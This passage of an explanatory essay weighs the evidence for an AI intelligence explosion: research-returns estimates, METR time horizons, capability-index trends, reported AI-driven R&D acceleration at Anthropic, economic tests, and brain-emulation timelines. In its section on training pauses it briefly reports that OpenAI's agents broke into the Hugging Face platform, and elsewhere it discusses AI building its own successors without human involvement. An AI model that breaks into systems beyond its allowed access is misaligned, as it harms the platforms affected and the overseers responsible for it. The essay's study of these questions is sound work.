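The weight *γ* sets how much computing matters. The outcome of the argument depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. At *σ* = 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. Above 1, adding researchers can make up for any shortage of chips.

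Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and AI multiplies research labor a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same. Research effort then rises about 330-fold if *σ* is 2.58, 32-fold if it is 1, twofold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is 0.

When *σ* is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that *r* is above 1. When *σ* is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise a company's research effort only up to a limit. Growth could then explode only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone would then already have set off an explosion.

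They estimated *σ* from how much labor and computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose over that period, while the price of a given amount of computing fell sharply. If companies can easily replace labor with computing, they should have moved strongly toward computing, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when labor became 1% more expensive relative to computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee.

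Whitfill and Wu then made a different assumption, that researchers can test an idea properly only on a model nearly as large as the best ones, so what matters is how many such experiments a company can afford. Leading models grew so fast that the cost of one experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more thinking by researchers cannot replace large experiments.

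So the same 27 data points, one for each company in each year, support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first version uses better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the training runs should have changed the result less.

Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their figures for staff include people who do no research, and they pieced together many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

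Much may depend on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is nearly as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same resources. Whitfill and Wu treat the advantage of small trials as fixed. But AI researchers who got steadily better at learning from small trials would ease the bottleneck even if *σ* were low.

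### Why estimates of *r* disagree

Even if computing is not a bottleneck, *r* still has to be above 1. Tadepalli collects the published estimates of *r* and adds his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). One of the published estimates comes from *Estimating idea production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024), and two more come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025).

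| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Software studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the running of language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Forethought | None given | 1–4 | Several fields |

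Four of the five central values are above 1, but only one of those four has a range entirely above 1. Some of the estimates draw on the same data, so they aren't independent. Tadepalli calculated the range for chess from a standard error of 0.15 in the original paper. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence in that paper as imperfect and mixed.

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing how fast software improves by how fast research effort grows, and both numbers are uncertain. For effort, Tadepalli uses the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For software, he combines four measurements of how fast the computing needed for a fixed result has fallen. Each of them, divided by the same growth in staff, gives a different *r*:

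| What needed less computing | Improvement per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

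The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as training runs get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Part of the apparent improvement in software may therefore have come from larger computers, and that part would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

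The first row is the most relevant to an explosion, because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a company can use. But it rests on a small set of models, covers only April 2024 to November 2025, and has a range of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. The staff figure covers a different period, starting in late 2022.

Counting only staff probably overstates *r*. If computing for experiments matters as much as staff, with *σ* equal to 1, and has grown fourfold a year like the largest training runs, then research effort has grown about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's figures give an *r* of about 0.8. The threshold that *r* must exceed for growth to explode would also rise to 2, because doubling the number of AI researchers with the number of chips fixed would add only 41% to research effort.

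### More researchers or better ones

The usual growth model for AI research implies that enough weak researchers can do the work of one brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides progress in AI into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

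An intelligence explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI companies get huge numbers of AI researchers who all have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't yet do. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and both values have to be above 1.

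The estimate of 1.07 is for efficiency, and Tadepalli gets 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He starts from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every four months since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of the growth to better software. Long tasks are rarer than short ones in the set he uses, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The calculation assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, and that the pattern in 96 test tasks holds for AI research as a whole.

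Tadepalli then drew a random value for each input from its plausible range, and repeated this 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in 7% both did. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

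His model leaves out two possibilities that would favor an explosion. AI might take over research completely, and it might become much better than people at choosing what to investigate, which he counts only as a gain in efficiency. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right and nothing can replace large experiments, progress would stall on a fixed stock of chips, even in the draws where both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

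## What do measurements up to 2026 show?

The published estimates of *r* leave an intelligence explosion possible but unproven. By 2026 researchers could also look for early signs of one in the performance of AI systems and inside the companies that build them. They had to find out whether AI was improving quickly, whether its rate of improvement was rising, and whether AI's own work on AI was causing that rise. Progress can be fast without speeding up, as when the number of transistors on a chip rose quickly for decades at a nearly steady rate. Even if AI progress did speed up, the cause could be that companies hired more people and bought more chips.

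### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the "50% time horizon". A model's horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

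METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

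A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much sooner. A model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some two-hour jobs. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals METR timed were new to the projects, so their times are closer to those of a new hire than of an experienced employee. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

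The horizon has grown exponentially, but its doubling time depends on the period:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two shorter doubling times come from Time Horizon 1.1, an update that METR (2026) published in January. METR's previous estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new estimate is 89 days, partly because METR changed the set of tasks, and it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or eightfold growth a year.

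The tasks then became too easy. METR's original tasks took people from one second to 16 hours, as it notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is beyond the range they can measure, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable. It estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in spring 2026, as "at least" 16 hours.

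METR also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single horizon describes what AI can do.

### One speedup, then a steady rate

Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly AI Index, reports that models reach top scores within months on tests designed to last for years. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

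Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the rate increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's horizons also show an acceleration of about 40% in 2024.

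AI progress therefore sped up in 2024, but the best ECI scores have followed a straight line since then. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gives 165 for early September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on September 3, scored 167. The score rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Explosive growth would require a rate that kept rising, and one increase followed by two fairly steady years doesn't show that.

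### Is intelligence growing exponentially?

Anyone who says that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially has to say in what units. Here are three models measured in three ways:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings from one minute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.8 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 7.7 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 720 minutes | 9.5 | 155 |

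GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5. Progress measured in minutes was about twelve times as fast in the second interval as in the first. Measured in doublings, it was about 40% faster, and measured in ECI points, it was equally fast.

None of these units is the natural one. Epoch AI tested for acceleration using the logarithm of METR's horizon, which turns an exponential into a straight line. A steady rise in ECI points can also be expressed as exponential growth. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* uses a rule of thumb for Anthropic's version of the index that a five-point gain roughly doubles the chance of success at a given task. At 14 points a year, that chance would rise about sevenfold annually, as long as the task was hard enough to leave room for the increase. Chalmers avoided the problem of choosing a unit by arguing about particular abilities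 instead of intelligence.

A sudden change of pace is easier to interpret. If the pace of progress doubles overnight, it doubles on every smooth scale, because any smooth scale is almost straight over a short enough stretch. This is why the 2024 speedup shows up in both Epoch's points and METR's doublings.

METR also tried fitting a hyperbola to horizons from 2019 to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-curve too, because it saw no slowdown and small changes in the data would have moved the curve's ceiling enormously.

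### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a more recent acceleration comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company reported that AI had not sustainably doubled the pace of progress. However, it estimated at the time that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August 12 and October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

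Models that Anthropic had not released make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. As thezvi points out, somebody could argue this from the public models alone. In its November report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic accepted that a "change of slope" now fits the scores better than a single jump. It estimated the acceleration at 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28.

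Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One reason for the lower figure may be that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. On Epoch AI's scores, its best model was three points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026. A company that is catching up improves faster than the field as a whole, whether or not AI is doing its research.

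Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further cautions from METR. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

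Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

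The 80% figure matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of the company's research. In the Mythos 5.2 report, Anthropic said its use of the model had not doubled that pace. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of the data gave a factor of 2 or more. But those refits measure the whole acceleration. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's part would be a factor of about 1.7, and would barely reach 2 at the top of Anthropic's interval. The day after releasing the model, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

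In informal polls, employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that Anthropic's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were right, they would be consistent with a twofold acceleration because of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. If AI made half of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about 1.8 times as fast.

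### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. The company also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. These percentages measure how much of the work AI does but not how much that speeds up development of the next model, because AI could write nearly all the code while people still made the most important decisions.

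In a chart published by OpenAI and reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, or at least that OpenAI lets them spend freely.

Agents were less impressive in tests of what they can discover without help. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimized program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each in computing, but they made only small contributions.

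Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. In their model, an agent can make a real contribution without being able to take over the search. The technology writer Ramez Naam was similarly cautious in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

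Both arguments came before the newest models. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought the model probably couldn't fully automate Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. According to McCandlish's statement, METR concluded in its report on Anthropic that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

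According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others wrote in a September 2026 paper that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. METR's horizons give a similar date. Three months of work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings from 16 hours. Starting from spring 2026, five doublings would take until the end of 2027 at four months each, or until early 2029 at seven. This estimate assumes that success on half of METR's tidy tasks carries over to messy research.

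### Would the acceleration continue by itself?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI making any contribution to AI research from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or computing power. Such an acceleration is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

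By one calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. The best models gain 14 points a year, over which 9% per point multiplies productivity by 3.3, while 15% would multiply it by 7. The gain per point is rising, so it could reach 15% soon.

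In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call this calculation very loose and a first draft. The calculation also predates METR's report on Anthropic. That report doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic had a growing supply of computing power as well as better AI. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion.

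### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in economic data. In his model, growth explodes if companies can easily replace labor with computers and software, which means an elasticity of substitution above 1. In that case, companies use more computing as it gets cheaper, owners of capital receive a growing share of income, and productivity grows faster and faster.

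Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, was not speeding up. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be roughly a century away if those trends continued.

More recent American data are mixed:

- **Productivity.** Output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. That is faster than in the 2010s, but no faster than during the Internet boom around 2000.
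- **Capital's share.** Labor's share of business income fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. This fits Nordhaus's model, but the decline began long before companies used chatbots.
- **Investment.** Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share of computing in the capital stock is therefore likely to be rising faster than when Nordhaus wrote.

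The evidence for a singularity now looks somewhat stronger than it did in 2021, but it still doesn't include the most important result, a sustained acceleration of productivity. That might come late, because businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

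In software, AI's gains can shrink before they reach customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This resembles the gap between narrow and broad abilities that Cunningham and colleagues warned of.

### Has the Singularity begun?

Several leaders of AI companies have said or hinted that the Singularity is under way, but they don't all mean the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He explained that scientists were already using AI to do AI research faster, and called this a "larval" form of self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic support that modest claim, but not the idea of an event horizon that blocks prediction. Altman made predictions for the following years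 in the same essay.

Elon Musk posted in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" but did not define the word, so no measurement could test his claim. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke of the "foothills" of the Singularity, which suggests that the fastest progress is still to come. That is consistent with a speedup that may not yet sustain itself.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro reserve "recursive self-improvement" for technology that has fully automated its own improvement, while other writers apply the term to any feedback. By the stricter definition, it had not yet happened in May 2026, when Clark gave about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028.

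Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the Singularity as growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail. By that definition, it had clearly not begun by late 2026, because standard economics easily explains productivity growth of 2% or 3% a year.

### Pauses in training

The trend also depends on companies' choices. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company said in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called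 for the whole industry to slow down.

Short pauses hardly show up in the measurements. At a growth rate of 14 ECI points a year, a two-week halt reduces the gain by about half a point, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A six-month halt would reduce it by seven points.

Withholding a finished model flattens the public trend, but researchers inside the company can still use the model to build the next one. Epoch AI's trend line implies that a new leading model released on January 1, 2027 should score between 166 and 176. A lower score could mean that research had slowed, or only that companies were withholding their best models.

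## Where does a date near 2060 come from, and would an AI takeoff bring it forward?

The date comes mainly from Sandberg's 2014 simulation of how long whole brain emulation might take. He first got a median of 2059, then 2064 after he changed his data on the price of computing. Each median is based on 100,000 random scenarios and leaves out those in which emulation never arrives.

### Three dates, of which the latest counts

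Sandberg assumes that emulation requires affordable computers, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Each scenario gives each of these three requirements a random arrival date.

The hardware date takes the most steps to calculate. For each scenario, he draws the level of detail that the emulation needs, most often a close model of how neurons behave electrically, and converts it into a computing requirement. He also draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion. To project prices, he fits an S-curve to computers picked at random from a historical data set, so the trend differs between scenarios. The hardware date is the first year in which the budget buys enough computing to run one brain at normal speed.

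For scanning, Sandberg assumes that large-scale work starts at a random date in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, give or take ten. He chose a decade because large engineering projects such as sequencing the human genome took about that long. He gives the neuroscience the same starting date but a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. He calls it the hardest part to estimate, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until the work is well under way.

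Emulation arrives only when the last of the three does, so it comes later than a forecast for any one of them would suggest. Suppose each had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, independently of the others. The chance of having all three by then would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the combined chance to reach 50%, each would need a chance of about 79%. The combined chance drops less in Sandberg's simulation, because scanning and neuroscience share a starting date and so tend to be early or late together.

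For the same reason, a forecaster who overlooks a step will predict a date that is too early. Alstott argued that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that slow progress in one of the others could delay the whole project. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, for example, counts a simulated body and environment as a separate requirement. A fourth independent step with the same odds would cut the 12.5% to about 6%.

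### What came out

Sandberg ran the simulation with two sets of data on computing, and then again with an exponential in place of the S-curve:

| Computing trend | Median | Middle half of the dates | Hardware never good enough | What usually came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, data from Nordhaus | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of scenarios | Neuroscience (51%) |
| S-curve, data from Koh and Magee | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of scenarios | Hardware (56%) |
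| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Does not apply | Hardware |

Both medians count only the scenarios in which emulation arrives, so neither is the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. With the data that gave 2059, computing leveled off too soon in just over half of all scenarios, so the chance of an emulation before 2059 was about 24%, and it never reached 50%, however late the date. With the data that gave 2064, the chance by that year was 40%, and it reached 50% only in the early 2070s.

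Sandberg warned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation will fail. It reflects only the price of computing. He also assumed that a computer can reproduce what a brain does and that a scan can capture everything relevant, because he saw no way to put a probability on either.

### Why removing the ceiling made the date later

Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to its S-curve. He could accept that the price of computing would fall more slowly, but not that it would soon stop falling for good. In the version he read, prices came close to their floor by about 2040. He found it wildly implausible that growing brains in wombs would forever remain cheaper than running minds on factory-made machines, as this implied. He also complained that the largest budget never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing.

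The exponential delayed the median date for emulation by half a century, even though it has no floor. Its single growth rate has to fit the whole historical record, including the decades when computing improved slowly, whereas an S-curve can follow the faster growth around 2000 before it bends. Removing the floor still guarantees that the hardware will eventually be good enough, as Hanson wanted.

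Sandberg could have fitted a faster exponential by using only recent data, but he pointed out that a modeler can get almost any growth rate by choosing where the trend begins. By Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar doubled about every 25 months on average over the twentieth century. From 2005 to 2023 it doubled about every 16 months, which is some evidence against 2115.

The choice of curve moved the median by 51 years, almost twice the width of the middle half of the dates around 2064. The ranges in the table therefore understate how uncertain the forecast is. Some of the scenarios are also physically doubtful. In the most optimistic 5%, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second, hundreds of times the limit that Sandberg cites for a kilogram of matter. He told readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the simulation mostly combines his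 own guesses. The simulation is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the date changes.

*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* is sometimes a second source for a date in the early 2060s. In the 2013 paper, Daniel Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale asked whether emulation was plausible within fifty years, or by 2063. They described four scenarios and thought the most likely was one in which emulation succeeds and people use it fairly cooperatively. But they chose the deadline in advance, so their conclusion isn't evidence for 2063 over 2055 or 2070. They also thought much depended on tiny probes that could collect data inside a living brain, and nobody has built probes that can cover a whole brain.

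### How the guesses look in 2026

The hardware assumption is the most outdated. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, estimates that 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips could run one human brain at normal speed. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The largest budget in Sandberg's range, $1 billion, would pay to run them for almost three years.

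The estimate is rough, and the author used Claude extensively for the calculations. It also assumes that a simplified electrical model of each neuron is enough. If an emulation has to track the molecules inside neurons, hardware could still arrive last. But if the estimate is about right, the hardware is nearly ready, and the 2115 date no longer matters because it assumes that hardware develops slowly. The forecast then depends on scanning and neuroscience, the two inputs for which Sandberg had the least evidence.

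His range of starting dates also needs correcting. By 2026, twelve of the thirty years had passed without an industrial effort to scan a human brain. If such an effort is still equally likely to start in any year up to 2044, its average starting date moves from 2029 to 2035. It could also start after 2044. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation.

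Sandberg's wide spread for neuroscience may still be too narrow. Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the animal faithfully. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that one reason is a shortage of recordings of neural activity. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's 300 neurons for a few minutes.

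Researchers can now record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. At that pace, going from one million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take another 16 doublings, or about six decades. Schons therefore expects researchers to work out the activity of large brains from their structure and chemistry, which they can examine in dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative and says surprisingly little work has gone into it.

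Schons's own optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s, but he allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. His estimate therefore doesn't apply to uploading a particular person with their own memories and personality.

### What superhuman AI could speed up

None of these dates allows for an AI takeoff. The people most hopeful about a takeoff expect AI to solve the neuroscience, which is the least predictable part. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarizes a meeting in Oxfordshire where several of them spoke. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought that transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, could learn the structural "language" of the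 brain much as they had learned human language. He estimated that scanning every synapse (a junction between neurons) would cost under $100 million.

David Dalrymple of Oxford planned for uploading assuming that transformative AI was ten years away. He would swell brain tissue so that its connections are visible under ordinary microscopes, label the receptors at each synapse, and use AI to fill in whatever the images can't show. His team would then check the results against living slices of human brain and lab-grown clumps of brain tissue.

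McIntyre's price looks far too low. The LessWrong analysis estimates that scanning a human brain with improved microscopes would cost about $4 billion, and Schons, extrapolating from mice, estimates about $100 billion for the first scan. But AI has already removed much of one obstacle, the human work of correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for these corrections. Google's PATHFINDER software has since reduced the correction work about 80-fold, according to Schons.

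If that reduction holds for a whole mouse brain, the total bill falls by a factor of roughly 25 to 38. Imaging then rises from a few percent of the cost to more than half, so better tracing software can save little more. Schons expects the same pattern across the whole project. He is skeptical that AI's gains will multiply, because emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, and many require people to handle tissue at a pace limited by chemical reactions.

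### From superhuman AI to the first upload

The LessWrong analysis asks how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and soon became superintelligent. The author assumes that the AI would do all the design, programming and image analysis almost for free. What remains is laboratory work:

| Stage | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change with experience | Growing each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months | 3–12 |
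| Testing on mice | Scanning at least one mouse brain and comparing the emulation's behavior with the animal's | 2–4 |
| Scanning a human brain | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue | 2–4 |

Most of the stages have to happen in sequence, and their ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months is possible if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment, but thinks it is more likely to take over a year.

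Nobody knows how many experiments the first stage needs. A million measurements of single neurons would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Molecular simulations could replace some of these measurements. A simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one made on a real neuron, but an AI could find cheaper ways to run simulations, while it can't make neurons grow much faster.

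Testing could also take longer than the table allows. An emulation might behave normally for an hour and still form memories wrongly. Drugs, sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people learn, so a small error in the emulation's learning rule could make the emulated person's personality drift slowly. Checking whether an emulated mouse ages like a real one takes as long as the real mouse takes to age. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the scan misses a molecule that turns out to matter, the same person can't be scanned again.

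The author doubts that a superintelligence could avoid all this with a fundamentally better scanner. The scanner would have to read petabytes of data from structures about 15 nanometers across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimeters of tissue, and no known method can do that in a living brain. Kurzweil expects nanobots to do this. The author admits not trying very hard to work out what else a superintelligence might invent.

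The analysis is about whether emulated people could help to supervise the first superintelligent AI, and for that purpose a delay of a year or more matters. It matters much less to a forecast for 2060. If superhuman AI arrived in 2045 and the work took five times as long as the slowest total in the table, the first upload would still come by 2054. So even on a skeptic's schedule, a takeoff by about mid-century would bring uploading forward, provided that somebody wants to pay for the work.

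### Who would still want emulations?

At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell named two motives for uploading people: to use the copies as workers and to let the originals live on. He argued that emulations can't compete as workers unless they cost no more than AGI.

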